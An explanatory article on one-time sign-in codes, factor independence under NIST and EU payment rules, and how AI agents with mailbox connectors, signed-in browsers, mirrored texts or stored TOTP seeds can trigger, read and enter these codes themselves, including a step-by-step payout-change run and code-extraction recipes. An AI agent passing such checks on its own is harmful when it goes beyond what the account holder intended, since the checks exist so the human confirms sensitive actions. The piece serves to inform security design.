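# One-time codes delivered to channels an AI agent can also read

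## How one-time codes work and why websites ask for them

A one-time code is a short number or string that a website accepts once, or for a short time, as extra evidence that the right person is using an account. Most people know it as six digits in an email, text message or authenticator app. Websites ask for these codes at sign-in, and many ask again before an action that could do lasting harm.

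A potter who sells through an online marketplace signs in one morning and, that afternoon, tries to change the bank account that receives her earnings. Before saving the new account number, the marketplace emails a six-digit code to the address it has on file and asks her to enter it. She finds the code in her inbox and types it in, and the marketplace saves the change. The only new fact this establishes is that whoever asked for the change could also read that mailbox.

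The marketplace did not ask for her password again in the afternoon because she was still in a session. When she signed in, the server sent her browser a long random string, the session secret, which the browser keeps in a cookie and sends back with every request. The server treats any request that carries the secret as hers, so anyone who copies the cookie or sits down at her unlocked laptop can use her account freely.

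A step-up check narrows that gap by demanding extra proof of identity before a sensitive action, even though the user is already signed in. Developers also call it "sudo mode". Vaadin, which makes tools for building web applications, lists a component for this purpose in its add-on directory, with a 100-euro bank transfer as the example. The component asks for a fingerprint, a face scan or the device PIN to check that the person at the keyboard is still the user and not "a colleague who found the laptop unlocked".

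Evidence of identity comes in three kinds, or factors: something the user knows (a password), something the user has (a phone or a hardware key) and something the user is (a fingerprint). Two-factor or multi-factor authentication (2FA or MFA) means asking for more than one kind. The second factor adds protection only if having the first doesn't help a thief get it. This property is called factor independence.

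The current US rules on one-time codes come from *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* counts an authenticator app as "something you have", since a correct code shows that the user holds the device that made it. A phone that receives texts also counts, as an out-of-band device, meaning one that the service contacts over a separate route from the one the user is signing in on. A mailbox doesn't fit the "something you have" category well, because people can open it from any computer. NIST rules out email for out-of-band authentication, though it still allows emailed codes for confirming an address or recovering an account. Many websites outside the government email login codes anyway.

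### Codes that a server draws

The potter's code is the simpler kind. The server generates a random number, stores it with her account and an expiry time, and sends it to a channel such as a mailbox or phone number. If the digits that come back match the stored ones and the time has not run out, the server allows the action and deletes its copy, so the same digits will not work twice. NIST asks that these codes have at least six digits from a proper random generator, expire within ten minutes, and work only once.

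The documentation of Jampack's *Resend and Redis*, part of a starter kit for web developers, describes a simple implementation. Before deleting an account, the software emails the user a six-digit code and stores a hash of it for ten minutes. The server can check a guess against the hash, which is a scrambled version of the code, but someone who reads the database does not see the code itself. The user gets five attempts and must wait sixty seconds before requesting another email. A correct entry produces a short-lived token, which the deletion step then uses up.

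Six digits allow only a million different codes, so two users can receive the same one. This caused a problem for GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, because its database required every stored hash to be unique. According to GitLab's *Create unique digests for email verification tokens*, two users with the same code produced the same hash, and the second save failed with an error. The developers changed the hashing but did not need to change the codes, since two people can safely hold the same code as long as each code works only for its own account.

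### Codes that an app computes

With an authenticator app, the website doesn't have to send the user a code. At set-up the website creates a secret, called the seed, and usually displays it as a QR code, which the user scans with the app. The server and the app then hold the same seed, and each can work out the current code without contacting the other. The usual method is TOTP (time-based one-time password), which M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011) set out for the Internet Engineering Task Force in *TOTP*.

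The app first turns the time into a whole number, T:

T = (seconds since the start of 1970, UTC) ÷ 30, rounded down

The app then feeds the seed and T into HMAC, a function that mixes a secret key with a message and returns a string of fixed length. Nobody can predict the string without the key. In the common version the string is 20 bytes long, which is too long to type, so the app shortens it. The shortening method comes from *HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005), an older scheme that used a counter where TOTP uses the clock.

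To shorten the string to a code, the app reads its last four bits as a number from 0 to 15. It skips that many bytes from the start of the string, takes the next four, and sets their top bit to zero so that every processor treats the result as a positive number. The last six decimal digits of that number are the code. In the 2005 document's example, the string ends in the hexadecimal byte 5a. The final "a" stands for ten, and the four bytes after the first ten are 50 ef 7f 19, or 1,357,872,921 in decimal, so the code is 872921.

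In one set of test values that programmers use to check their TOTP software, the seed is the text "12345678901234567890" and the clock is set to 59 seconds after the start of 1970.

- 59 ÷ 30 is a little under 2, so T = 1.
- HMAC and the cut to four bytes give the hexadecimal number 41397eea, which is 1,094,287,082. This value appears in the table of the 2005 document that RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* reproduces.
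- The last six digits are 287082, and that is the code.

The 2011 document lists the eight-digit code 94287082 for the same moment, and its last six digits are the six-digit code. One second later, the clock reads 60, T becomes 2, and the six-digit code changes to 359152.

Clocks drift and people type slowly, so servers allow some extra time. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend that a server also accept the code from the previous step, which keeps each code valid for sixty seconds after it first appears. A user who looks at the app partway through a step therefore has between thirty and sixty seconds to enter the code. The server must refuse a code it has already accepted. If a user's codes fail, Resend, an email-sending service, advises setting the phone's clock to update automatically.

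Even a large collection of old codes doesn't help a thief predict the next one any better than guessing. But anyone who has the seed can produce every future code. A code that is still valid also works for anyone who sees it, because the calculation doesn't depend on who types it. The 2011 document notes in its security section that a third party who gets a code before the user has used it can use it first.

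### The odds of a lucky guess

For an attacker who can see neither the code nor the seed, guessing is the best available method. M'Raihi and colleagues give the chance of success as

s × v ÷ 10^d

where d is the number of digits, v is the number of tries and s is how many codes the server would accept at that moment. Five tries at a single six-digit code therefore succeed 5 times in a million. If a TOTP server also takes the code from the previous step, s is 2 and the chance doubles to 10 in a million. NIST's outer limit of 100 failed attempts in a row works out at 1 in 10,000 for a single valid code.

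These figures hold only if an attacker can't get around the limit on tries. If a service allowed five guesses per code but reset the count whenever the user asked for a new code, an attacker could keep guessing forever. NIST prevents this by requiring that a new code not reset the count of failures. The 2005 document also requires the limit to apply across login sessions, since an attacker could otherwise open many at once and guess in all of them.

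An attacker with a long list of stolen passwords can also spread guesses across many accounts. Five tries on each of 200,000 accounts would open one account on average. That is little gain for a million attempts, and the traffic is hard to hide.

### The attacker the code was built to stop

One-time codes are designed to stop a distant attacker who has a stolen password. Because people reuse passwords, when one website leaks its list, criminals try the same names and passwords on hundreds of others, a practice known as credential stuffing. If a website also asks for a code, a criminal who doesn't have the victim's phone or mailbox can't log in with the password alone.

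Services still give credential stuffing as a reason for emailing codes. Novu, which makes notification software, emails a code when a valid password arrives from a new device, and describes the feature as its defence against credential stuffing. GitLab's *Email-based One Time Passwords (OTP)*, a manual for its operations staff, explains how to switch emailed codes off in an emergency and lists the consequence: "Credential stuffing attacks possible while disabled".

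A step-up check applies the same defence against an intruder who is already in the account. A thief who has copied the potter's session cookie can browse her orders but cannot change the payout account without access to her email. Codes protect much less against a fake website that asks the victim for the code and passes it to the real site within seconds. NIST says that neither app codes nor out-of-band codes are resistant to phishing.

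The early designers also assumed that a person would read and enter the code. In 2005, codes typically came from a small device with a display, and the HOTP document requires that the user be able to read the value easily and enter it. The document prefers digits to letters because they are easier to enter on a phone. The protocol did not check that a person had copied the code from one device to the other, because at the time there was little reason to.

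### Who still asks for them

Passkeys are the main newer alternative to one-time codes. They replace the typed digits with a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device or in a password manager. Codes are still very common, and some services have expanded their use this year.

GitLab (2026) announced in January that everyone who signs in to GitLab.com with a password would need a second factor. According to GitLab's *Troubleshooting two-factor authentication*, the rule has applied since April, and users who have set up no other second factor get an emailed code by default. The site accepts passkeys and other devices that use WebAuthn (the web standard behind passkeys), authenticator app codes, and emailed codes. GitLab's *Two-factor authentication* states that an emailed code has six digits and lasts 60 minutes. That is six times as long as NIST would allow.

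An organisation that uses GitLab can require its members to use 2FA. GitLab's *Email One-Time Passwords (Email OTP) development* says that only app codes and WebAuthn satisfy such a policy, so an emailed code does not count. The emailed code is a minimum protection for people who would otherwise have only a password.

OpenAI uses codes both at login and as a step-up check. OpenAI's *Why Am I Being Asked to Verify My Login?* lists the triggers: a new device, an unusual location, a change to sensitive account information, or a security check that the user has requested. The user gets either a six-digit code by email or a notification in the ChatGPT phone app to approve or refuse. If the notification does not arrive, the user can choose email instead, so access to the mailbox is enough to pass the check on an ordinary account. OpenAI's stated aim is that "only you—or someone you authorize" can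 get in, which leaves some room for helpers. Chong (2026), in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, reports that members of OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme must now log in with a hardware-backed passkey. Chong writes for Yubico, which sells such hardware.

Resend is the most recent case. *Resend Adds Identity Check Protection for API Keys and MFA* (Touil, 4 December 2026) reports that the company now asks every user to confirm their identity before creating an API key (a long password that lets a program use the service directly), approving an outside app, changing MFA settings or inviting a team member. These are good points for a check because each action can give someone access that outlasts the session. *Resend Adds Team MFA Enforcement* (Touil, 3 December 2026) reports that administrators can now require MFA for a whole team. Members who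 do not set it up lose access to the dashboard after seven days, but API keys keep working, so a thief who managed to create one would not have to pass the login check again.

At sign-in, Resend asks for a code from an authenticator app. A user who has lost the app can enter a recovery code, which works once and turns MFA off. It is unclear from these rules whether the new identity check accepts the same app code, an emailed code or something else. The difference matters because software with access to the user's email could read an emailed code.

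### How an AI agent comes to be in the account

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal for a user by taking actions. It opens a page, reads it, fills in a form, looks at the result and picks the next step. It needs access to the user's accounts to be of much use, and it can get this in several ways. It may operate a browser where the user is already signed in, so that it acts inside the user's session and the website receives the same cookie as always. The user may give it a password or let a password manager fill one in. The user may also set up a connector, which is a standing permission for the agent to read or act in another service without using its web page.

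Connectors have become easy to set up. Resend's *OAuth Support*, from July 2026, describes the usual procedure. An app sends the user to a consent screen. If the user approves, the app receives a token that allows certain actions and that the user can revoke at any time. The procedure also works for programs that host AI agents. Resend's *Changelog* lists a connector for Anthropic's Claude and plugins for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Mailboxes, calendars and file stores offer similar permissions.

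Suppose the potter has an agent of this kind in her browser, and has also connected it to her mailbox so it can sort her orders. She asks it to change her payout account. The marketplace emails a six-digit code to the address on file, and the agent can open the message as easily as she can. The agent's reach, meaning everything it can read, operate or trigger with the access she has given it, now includes both the session and the code.

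## What it means for two factors to be independent

The marketplace in the example relies on few intruders having access to both the potter's session and her mailbox. Their number depends on how often someone who has gained access to one can also gain access to the other, which can be stated exactly as a conditional probability.

### The chance of passing both checks

An attacker who has to pass two checks succeeds with probability

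P(both) = P(first) × P(second given first)

The last term is the chance that an attacker who has already passed the first check will pass the second. Two factors are independent in the strict sense when attackers in general have the same chance of passing the second check.

In an invented example, a service has 10,000 accounts. Over a year, thieves steal the passwords to 100 of them (1%) and break into the mailboxes behind 200 of them (2%). If the two kinds of theft are unrelated, 2% of the 100 accounts with a stolen password also have a mailbox that was broken into. That is two accounts, or 0.02% of the total (1% × 2%).

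Now suppose that all 100 people whose passwords were stolen also used that password for their email. Every thief can then read the code, so the codes stop none of them. The last term is 100%, and the result is 1% × 100% = 1%.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If one password thief in ten could read the code, the result would be 0.1%, which is five times the figure under strict independence but a tenth of the figure for a password alone. A service can therefore tolerate some dependence as long as the last term stays low. Independence doesn't guarantee that it will. If a website allowed unlimited guesses, a thief could pass the code check just as easily without the password as with it, so the code would be independent of the password but add almost no protection.

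### Independent of which attacker?

The 2% in the example is an average over very different attackers. Suppose (the figures are still invented) that strangers bought 95 of the 100 stolen passwords from a leaked list, and that malware on the owners' own computers captured the other five. The strangers get into the mailbox 2% of the time. The malware always gets in, because the owners keep their email open in the browser. The expected number of takeovers is

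95 × 2% + 5 × 100% = 1.9 + 5 = 6.9

About seven accounts are taken over instead of two. Malware stole only one password in twenty, but it accounts for five of the seven takeovers. A service that evaluated its codes only against leaked passwords would miss most of its losses.

Whether a code is independent of a password depends on the attacker. A practical test is to list everything a particular attacker can read, operate or trigger, and check whether both factors are on the list. For example, a criminal abroad can't reach a code generator in a desk drawer, but a housemate who has also seen the password on a sticky note can.

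Shared phones are an ordinary example. In the NIST guidelines, Temoshok and colleagues advise services to let several people register the same phone, because some families receive everyone's codes on one phone. For those families, the code still protects against strangers but does very little against a relative who knows the password.

An attacker's access also includes anything they can trigger. For example, someone who can read a mailbox doesn't need to find a code already there, because they can press "send code" to get one.

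*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, counting an approval as a second factor only if an attacker who compromises the agent still cannot produce it. The potter's emailed code fails that test because her agent can open the email.

### Number, type, steps and route

People usually describe a login by features that are easier to see than independence, such as how many factors it has, but more factors do not always help. Ang, Chekole and Zhou (2024), in *Excavating Vulnerabilities Lurking in Multi-Factor Authentication Protocols*, reviewed published designs for multi-factor login and found critical weaknesses in ten of them, including a lack of independence between factors. Most of the ten had appeared in leading security journals and conferences, and most of their designers had supplied formal security proofs that missed the flaws.

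A proof of this kind holds only for the attacker its author assumed, and Ang and colleagues also list unrealistic assumptions about attackers among the problems. Many of the designs they reviewed were for connected devices and sensor networks, so the count of ten can't be used to estimate how often ordinary websites get this wrong.

The type of factor is a better guide, though a rough one. Something a person knows and something they have tend to be compromised on different occasions, which is the reason for mixing types. European payment law requires this mix. Someone who thought the requirement too strict challenged it in a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which publishes answers to questions about the law. The questioner described a phone that reads the chips in a customer's bank card and passport. The card and passport are both things the customer has, but the questioner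 argued that together they are more secure than a password and a texted code.

According to the reply in EBA's *Independence of the elements for SCA*, a payment provider must use at least two independent elements from different categories. It may then add more from the same category.

The questioner has a point about distant attackers, since a criminal in another country can't reach either chip. But travellers often carry their card and passport in the same bag, and a thief who takes it gets both, though not a memorised password. Requiring factors of different types therefore helps, but it can't replace a check for independence. A single break-in can expose both a password and an authenticator app, even though they are of different types.

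"Two-step verification" means only that the user passes one check and then another. If a website asks for a password and then for a code sent to a mailbox with the same password, anyone who knows that password can pass both checks, so the two steps provide only one factor against that person.

Out-of-band delivery sends a code by a separate route. The marketplace's email travels to the potter separately from the web page where she is changing her payout account, but both end up in the same browser. Under Temoshok and colleagues' definition, a channel can count as out-of-band even if it ends on the device that the claimant (the person trying to sign in) is using, provided that the device doesn't leak information from one channel to the other "without the claimant's participation". The separate route protects the code while it travels, but once the code arrives, its protection depends on who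 can read it there.

### A seed stored beside the password

People weakened the independence of their own factors long before AI agents existed, usually for convenience. Many password managers can store a website's TOTP seed in the same entry as its password, which gives both to anyone who opens the vault.

1Password, whose password manager can store one-time codes beside passwords, accepts that a code stored this way is no longer a true second factor. It argues that the code is still useful because it expires, so a thief who captures a password on its way to a website can't sign in with it the next day.

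In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 people lose a website password in a year through a leak or a fake sign-in page, and 100 have their whole vault opened. A thief who has only the password also gets a working code 2% of the time.

- With no code at all, thieves can get into 1,100 accounts.
- With the seed on a separate phone, they get into 2% of 1,100, which is 22.
- With the seed in the vault, they get into 2% of 1,000 plus all 100 of the opened vaults, which is 120.

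Moving the seed from another device into the vault makes takeovers more than five times as common, but still prevents about nine in ten of those that would happen without a code. The vault is therefore a large improvement for someone who would otherwise turn codes off because a separate app is a nuisance, but a loss for someone who already keeps the seed on another device. The size of the improvement or loss also depends on how many vaults are opened, which nobody outside the vault company is likely to know.

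The NIST guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues allow a user who changes phones to export the seed to a cloud service that meets certain security requirements and download it to the new device. The website also has to store the seed itself, whereas for a password it can store a hash. A thief who broke deeply enough into the website could therefore generate valid codes no matter where the user had put the seed.

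### A mailbox that resets other accounts

Email creates a dependence that runs mostly one way. Someone who can open a person's mailbox can usually get into their marketplace account too, because most websites email a reset link when anyone clicks "forgot password". Knowing the marketplace password does little to help someone open the mailbox, unless the person reused it there.

This changes the result for the 10,000 accounts in the first example, where thieves had stolen 100 passwords and opened 200 mailboxes, with two accounts in both groups. If the website uses no codes but allows resets by email, thieves can take over any account whose password or mailbox they have, which is 100 + 200 − 2 = 298 accounts. Adding an emailed code protects the 98 accounts for which they have only the password. They can still take over the other 200 by resetting the password and then reading the code, so the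 chance of a takeover is 2%, a hundred times the 0.02% that came from simple multiplication.

The formula gives the same answer once the reset is included. A thief can supply a password, by theft or by reset, for 298 accounts, and can also supply the code for 200 of them. This raises the last term from 2% to 67%, even though thieves are no better at breaking into mailboxes.

Jin, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *SMS Goes Nuclear*, measured this kind of dependence across 201 popular services from Alexa, a ranking of websites. They set up test accounts and recorded 405 ways of signing in or resetting a password. They then examined how much access an attacker could gain by knowing a victim's phone number and reading the victim's text messages.

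| What the attacker needs besides the number and the texts | Websites | Mobile apps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.13% | 75.56% |
| One other account, opened first | 9.83% | 26.47% |
| Two layers of other accounts, each enough to open the next | 5.20% | 20.59% |
| Two layers, with some accounts supplying only part of what is needed | 2.89% | 8.82% |
| Out of reach through any of the accounts studied | 4.44% | 2.22% |

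The columns do not add up to 100%, because a service can offer several ways to reset a password. The top row matters most. A phone number is hardly a secret, so about three-quarters of these services had a way in that depended only on a text message. On many of them, the user would also have had a password and may well have thought of the text as an addition to it.

Jin and colleagues found that services were much more likely to accept a text message alone for a password reset than for a login. An attacker will use the easier route, so the formula should use the figure for the weakest way into the account, even if the login is stricter.

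The services in the middle rows of the table asked for extra proof of identity, such as a real name or an identity number. Accounts on other services often displayed these details to anyone who had logged in. Real names were visible in 49.20% of website accounts and 75.00% of app accounts, and phone numbers in 54.01% and 87.50%, respectively.

Email accounts were the most useful accounts to break into because, after text messages, emailed codes or links were the most common way to confirm an identity. Accounts at all four large email providers that the researchers examined, including Gmail and Outlook, could be opened with a text message alone. PayPal required both a texted and an emailed code to reset a password, but if a customer's Gmail account accepted a text message as proof, anyone who could read the customer's texts could get both codes.

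These results may be out of date, as the researchers warned that some of their cases might not match the latest versions of the apps. Many of the services the paper names are also Chinese. The percentages all assume an attacker who can already read the texts, so they don't show how often that happens. In their own tests, the researchers needed radio equipment within a few hundred metres of the victim to read the texts, a limit that doesn't apply to software that can read messages on the phone itself.

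### The US rule on email and text messages

The NIST guidelines require two distinct factors at their middle level of assurance. A common way to meet this requirement is to combine a password with a physical device the user holds, such as a phone that receives codes.

Temoshok and colleagues give three reasons for ruling out email as a channel for one-time codes. A mailbox may need only a password to open, other people may intercept messages in transit or on mail servers, and an attacker may reroute the mail by tampering with the internet's address system. The first reason concerns independence. If a password is enough to open the mailbox, then a password plus an emailed code amounts to two passwords, which may well be the same.

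The objection is much weaker for people who protect their mailbox with a passkey or a hardware key. The guidelines make no exception for them, which seems sensible because a website that sends a code usually can't detect how the recipient's mailbox is protected.

Text messages are allowed but "restricted", which means extra conditions apply. A service that texts codes must also offer other kinds of authenticator, partly because some people have poor phone coverage. Before it sends a code, it should check for signs that a criminal may have taken over the number, such as a new SIM card or a recent move to another phone company. It must also treat a change of registered number as the addition of a new authenticator and carry out the required checks. Otherwise, an intruder in the account could enter their own number and receive the codes. Temoshok and colleagues add that NIST may adjust the restricted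 status as threats and phone networks change.

The guidelines are meant to protect against theft, not against a user who willingly gives a secret to someone else. Temoshok and colleagues say few technical controls can detect or prevent such sharing. A user who connects an agent to a mailbox has arguably done something similar, perhaps without thinking of the codes that will arrive there.

### The European rule, and one phone for everything

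European payments law states the independence requirement more directly. Banks and other payment providers must use "strong customer authentication", which combines at least two elements from the three familiar types. Under the directive that requires this, the elements are independent when "the breach of one does not compromise the reliability of the others".

The detailed rule is Article 9 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). Providers must take measures, covering "technology, algorithms and parameters", to ensure that a breach of one element leaves the others reliable. Read as probability, this is close to the strict definition: an attacker who has gained the password should be no nearer to gaining the code. (A separate article ties each code to the amount and the payee.)

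This rule is harder to meet on a phone. When people banked on a computer and received codes on a phone, a thief generally had to compromise two devices. With a banking app, the customer enters the password on the same phone that receives the code. Article 9 calls such a phone a multi-purpose device and requires providers to "mitigate the risk" that follows if someone compromises it, which is a weaker standard than ensuring that the elements survive the compromise.

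In 2019 someone asked the EBA whether one phone could be used for both factors, and described three arrangements: a bank's website on a computer with codes texted to a phone, a banking app and texted codes on one phone, and a single app that takes the password and receives the code. The questioner thought the third unsatisfactory. According to the EBA's answer, *Separation of factors for strong customer authentication*, a password and a one-time code on the same phone "may constitute a valid strong customer authentication" as long as the provider has made sure that a breach of one does not compromise the other. A later answer, *Mobile Banking Services and SCA in the same app*, confirms that Article 9 doesn't stop a provider from putting banking and authentication in one app.

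This position is defensible because the number of devices is only a proxy for what an attacker can reach. A stranger with a leaked banking password can't read the customer's texts, whichever device the customer banks on. A thief who snatches a locked phone may see a code on the screen, though the NIST guidelines advise against showing codes there, but still lacks the password. The arrangement fails against a hostile app that can both record what the customer types and read incoming messages. For that attacker, the last term of the formula is close to 100%, and using two separate apps gives no more protection than using one.

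Article 9 therefore requires a provider to take three measures on a multi-purpose device. The provider must use separated secure execution environments, which are parts of the device that other software can't read. It must also have ways to make sure that neither the customer nor anyone else has altered the software or the device, and to limit the harm if someone has.

These rules remain in force, although the EU is replacing the law they rest on. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026), most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so even if it had entered into force at the start of November 2026, most of it would not apply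 before August 2028.

Until then, banks have to apply a rule written with tampering in mind to new kinds of software. The rule is an awkward fit for an assistant that a customer has allowed to read messages and operate the screen. The password and the code can both pass through the assistant, even though it need not alter the phone or the banking app and nobody has broken into anything.

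## Which codes an agent can read, channel by channel

An agent can pass a code check on its own if it can make the website issue a code and then read that code. The first step is usually trivial, because an agent in the user's signed-in browser can trigger a code by pressing "Save". Whether it can read the code depends on where the code arrives. One person's agent may be able to read a texted code while another's can't, because only the first person reads texts on a laptop.

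### Email through a connector

Anthropic's guide *Gmail* describes a typical way to connect an AI assistant, in this case Claude, to a mailbox. The user picks Gmail from a list in Claude's settings, signs in to Google and approves the permissions. Claude can then search the mailbox in any conversation where the user has turned on the Gmail connector. It can read messages but can't send or change them, or see images in them.

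Read-only access to a mailbox stops an agent from sending messages in the user's name, but it doesn't protect a one-time code, because the agent only needs to read the email to get the code. According to xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar*, the connector's basic read-only permission lets xAI's assistant, Grok, search by sender, subject and age and read the full text of each message.

Google also offers developers a narrower permission that shows an email's labels and headers but not its body. An agent with only that permission would miss the potter's code unless the marketplace put it in the subject line, as some services do so that people can read it from a notification. But the agent would also be unable to summarise a message or find a delivery date. None of Google's Gmail permissions covers ordinary mail but leaves out codes, so the company that makes the agent or the connector has to provide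 any such filter.

Once the user has approved the connector, the mailbox provider requires no further action from the user when a code arrives. A read-only connector can't enter the code on the marketplace's website, so the agent also needs a browser or another way to operate the site.

### Email in a signed-in tab

People who have never set up a connector may still have given an agent access to their email. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click, type, and open and switch between tabs. Anthropic says Claude has built-in knowledge of how to navigate Gmail. If the user is signed in to Gmail in that browser, the agent can open the inbox and read the newest message.

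To set up a connector, the user has to approve a request that names the mailbox, and can later remove the app from their Google account. When the agent uses a signed-in browser tab instead, Google receives ordinary requests carrying the user's own cookie, so there is no separate permission to remove. A connector can be read-only, but in a tab the agent can use every button the user can, including the ones that delete messages or set up forwarding. The agent can also take screenshots of the tab, so it can see a code inside an image, which Claude's connector would miss. The agent loses access through the tab when the user signs out, while a connector keeps working until someone disconnects it.

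The user's settings determine which actions need approval. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which the user may have to allow each action, but can also allow everything on a given website. In the automatic mode, the default in the newer side panel, Claude checks its own actions for safety and stops to ask only when it finds a reason to. In all modes, Claude needs the user's explicit permission before entering "potentially sensitive information" into a website, so it would have to ask before typing a six-digit code if the code counts as sensitive.

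Webmail is also making codes easier to retrieve. Nash (2026), in *The Future of Email Verification*, reports that Gmail now tries to find the code in a message and shows it in a banner with a "Copy code" button. Nash also describes an experimental browser feature that verifies an address without sending a message. If the user is signed in to a supported webmail provider, the browser and the provider produce a signed token that proves to a website that the address belongs to the user. An agent operating that browser could presumably get the token without opening the inbox. The feature is meant for confirming an address, and a website that used it as a step-up check would be testing only whether the browser was signed in to the user's webmail.

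### Text messages

An agent on a laptop may be able to read codes texted to a phone, because many people also read their texts on the laptop. Google's Messages has a web version that the user pairs with the phone, and a browser agent can open it in a tab, just as it opens webmail. The Messages app on a Mac can show texts sent to the owner's iPhone, but an agent needs to be able to see or control the desktop to read them.

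In both cases the user made two separate decisions, and may have paired the devices years before installing an agent. Security researchers anticipated the general problem. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on keeping a human in the loop when agents act, cites an earlier paper titled "How anywhere computing just killed your phone-based two-factor authentication".

If a texted code stays on the user's phone, the user has to type it in or tell it to the agent. 字母榜's *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (2026), a Chinese article on personal agents, reports that OpenAI's agent Dot can now use codes from a connected mailbox but may still need the user to take over when a code is sent by text.

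Some companies instead give the agent its own phone number. Giordano, in *How do AI agents handle 2FA / MFA?*, describes how Notte, which sells browsers and online identities for agents, does this. Each identity can have a mailbox, a password store and a phone number. The number is a real mobile number because websites may reject those from internet phone services. Texts to it go straight to the agent. This works well for accounts that the agent opens itself, but the potter's marketplace would keep texting the potter unless she changed the number on her account.

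### Authenticator codes

With TOTP, the website doesn't send a code, so the agent needs either the secret key (the seed) or a view of the authenticator app. Developers often give it the key. Browser Use's *2FA*, a guide for people who automate websites with the company's agent, tells them to copy the key when they set up two-factor login and paste it into the agent's instructions. The agent then runs a few lines of Python to compute the current code and types it in.

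AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an agent that attacks a customer's own web application to look for security holes. Its *Provide authentication credentials for penetration testing* describes a form where the customer enters the seed or uploads a picture of the QR code. The agent then generates a new code whenever a login page requires one. Notte stores the seed beside the password, and its software computes the code as it fills in the login form.

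Giving an agent an authenticator seed is riskier than connecting a mailbox. The agent can generate codes without requesting them, and no email arrives that might alert the user. The user can disconnect a mailbox with one click, but a seed pasted into an instruction keeps producing valid codes until the user sets up the authenticator again with a new seed.

If the seed is in a password manager, an agent that can see the unlocked vault on the screen can read the current code, and perhaps the seed as well, since 1Password has a "Show secret" option. With password-manager fill, the software enters the code without showing it to the model. Anthropic's version works with 1Password and has the user approve each request with a fingerprint or face scan. Even with that approval, the website receives a correct code in a session that the agent is operating.

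### Login links and backup codes

Some websites email a login link (a "magic link") instead of a code. The link contains a long random string, and opening it signs the user in. An agent can click the link in a webmail tab. An agent that reads the email through a connector needs the web address behind the button, which the connector may not pass on. 字母榜 reports that a user had xAI's Grok Bot register for three AI services in October, using the bot's own mailbox. The email from Claude contained only a login button, and the bot did not get the link behind it.

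This looks like a gap in one product, because other agents handle links without trouble. Aikido's *Handling Email Verification & Magic Links* describes a security-testing agent that watches an inbox during a test and clicks links as they arrive.

Backup codes are single-use codes that a website gives users in case they lose their phone. OpenAI calls its version recovery keys, offers them for accounts with its strictest login settings, and advises users to keep them somewhere safe. The website doesn't send these codes at login, so an agent's access depends entirely on where the user saved them. For many people, that is a text file in the downloads folder or a document in cloud storage. Anthropic offers a connector that searches and reads Google Drive files, and a user who turned it on to find an old invoice would also expose any backup codes saved there. The codes usually don't expire quickly,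 so an old list may still work.

The person or program logging in can often choose among these channels. For example, an agent that can't approve a login in OpenAI's phone app can ask for a code by email.

The table assumes that the agent can also operate the website that asks for the code.

| Channel | What the user allowed | What the agent can see | Can the agent trigger a code? | What is left for the human |
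|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email through a connector | Read access to the mailbox | The text of messages | Yes, from the website | Nothing, unless the product asks |
| Email in a signed-in tab | Control of the browser | Whatever the user would see | Yes, from the website | Nothing, or approving an action |
| Texts mirrored to a computer | Pairing with the phone, and control of the browser or desktop | Texts that reach the computer | Yes, from the website | Nothing while the pairing lasts |
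| Texts on the phone only | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, from the website | Reading and entering the code |
| TOTP with the seed | A copy of the seed | Every present and future code | No need, as it computes them | Nothing |
| TOTP with password-manager fill | Use of the saved login | Not the code | No need | Approving the fill |
| Login link | Access to the mailbox | The message, and usually the link | Yes, from the website | Nothing, or clicking a button the agent can't follow |
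| Backup codes | Access to the files or notes that hold them | Any unused codes | Only by making a new list in the account settings | Nothing, if the list is within reach |

### One payout change from start to finish

The potter's agent has her signed-in browser and a connector to her mailbox. A full run goes like this:

1. The potter gives the agent a new account number and asks it to update her payouts.
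2. The agent opens the marketplace's settings, fills in the number and presses "Save".
3. The marketplace holds the change, draws a six-digit code, emails it to the address on file and shows a box for the code.
4. This is where the agent used to stop and wait for a human to open the email. Now it searches the mailbox for a new message from the marketplace.
5. It opens the message and picks out the code.
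6. It types the code into the box and presses "Confirm".
7. The server accepts the code, saves the new account number and records a successful check.

The agent should wait for the code box to appear before it starts checking the inbox, because the website may not have sent the email until then. Browserless' *Log In via Email OTP*, a sample program for developers, does this.

Picking out the code is fiddlier than it sounds. Nylas, a company that connects software to mailboxes, publishes a recipe for it. The program first checks that the sender's address belongs to the right service and that the subject line contains a word such as "code" or "verification". It then strips the formatting from the message and tries three searches in order:

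- a number of four to eight digits that comes shortly after a word such as "code"
- any six-digit number standing alone
- any number of four to eight digits

If all three fail, the program sends the text to a small language model and asks for the code and nothing else.

Suppose the marketplace writes: "You asked to move your payouts to the account ending 6402. Your verification code is 730518. It expires in 10 minutes." The first search finds 730518 because it comes right after "code is". But if the marketplace had written the code with a space, as "730 518", the first two searches would find nothing and the third would return 6402, the end of the account number. The program would not call the language model, because it does so only when every search fails. An agent that reads the whole email like a person is less likely to pick the wrong number, and most websites allow another try if it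 does.

Ten minutes is plenty of time for all of this. 字母榜 reports that Ari Weinstein, who works on computer use at OpenAI, thinks its agents already operate a computer faster than an ordinary person. The potter did nothing after step 1, and the server's record of step 7 doesn't include who read the email.

### Tools that fetch codes

Software companies openly sell and document tools that read one-time codes from email. Nylas' *Extract OTP and 2FA codes from email* describes a single command that finds the latest code in a connected mailbox and copies it to the clipboard, usually in under a second. It works with Gmail, Microsoft 365, Yahoo, iCloud and most other email services. The guide's main use is software testing, where a program signs up for a website, waits three seconds for the email, fetches the code and submits it. Testers had long found this step a nuisance because an automated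 test couldn't open Gmail. The same command would also fetch a code for a payout change.

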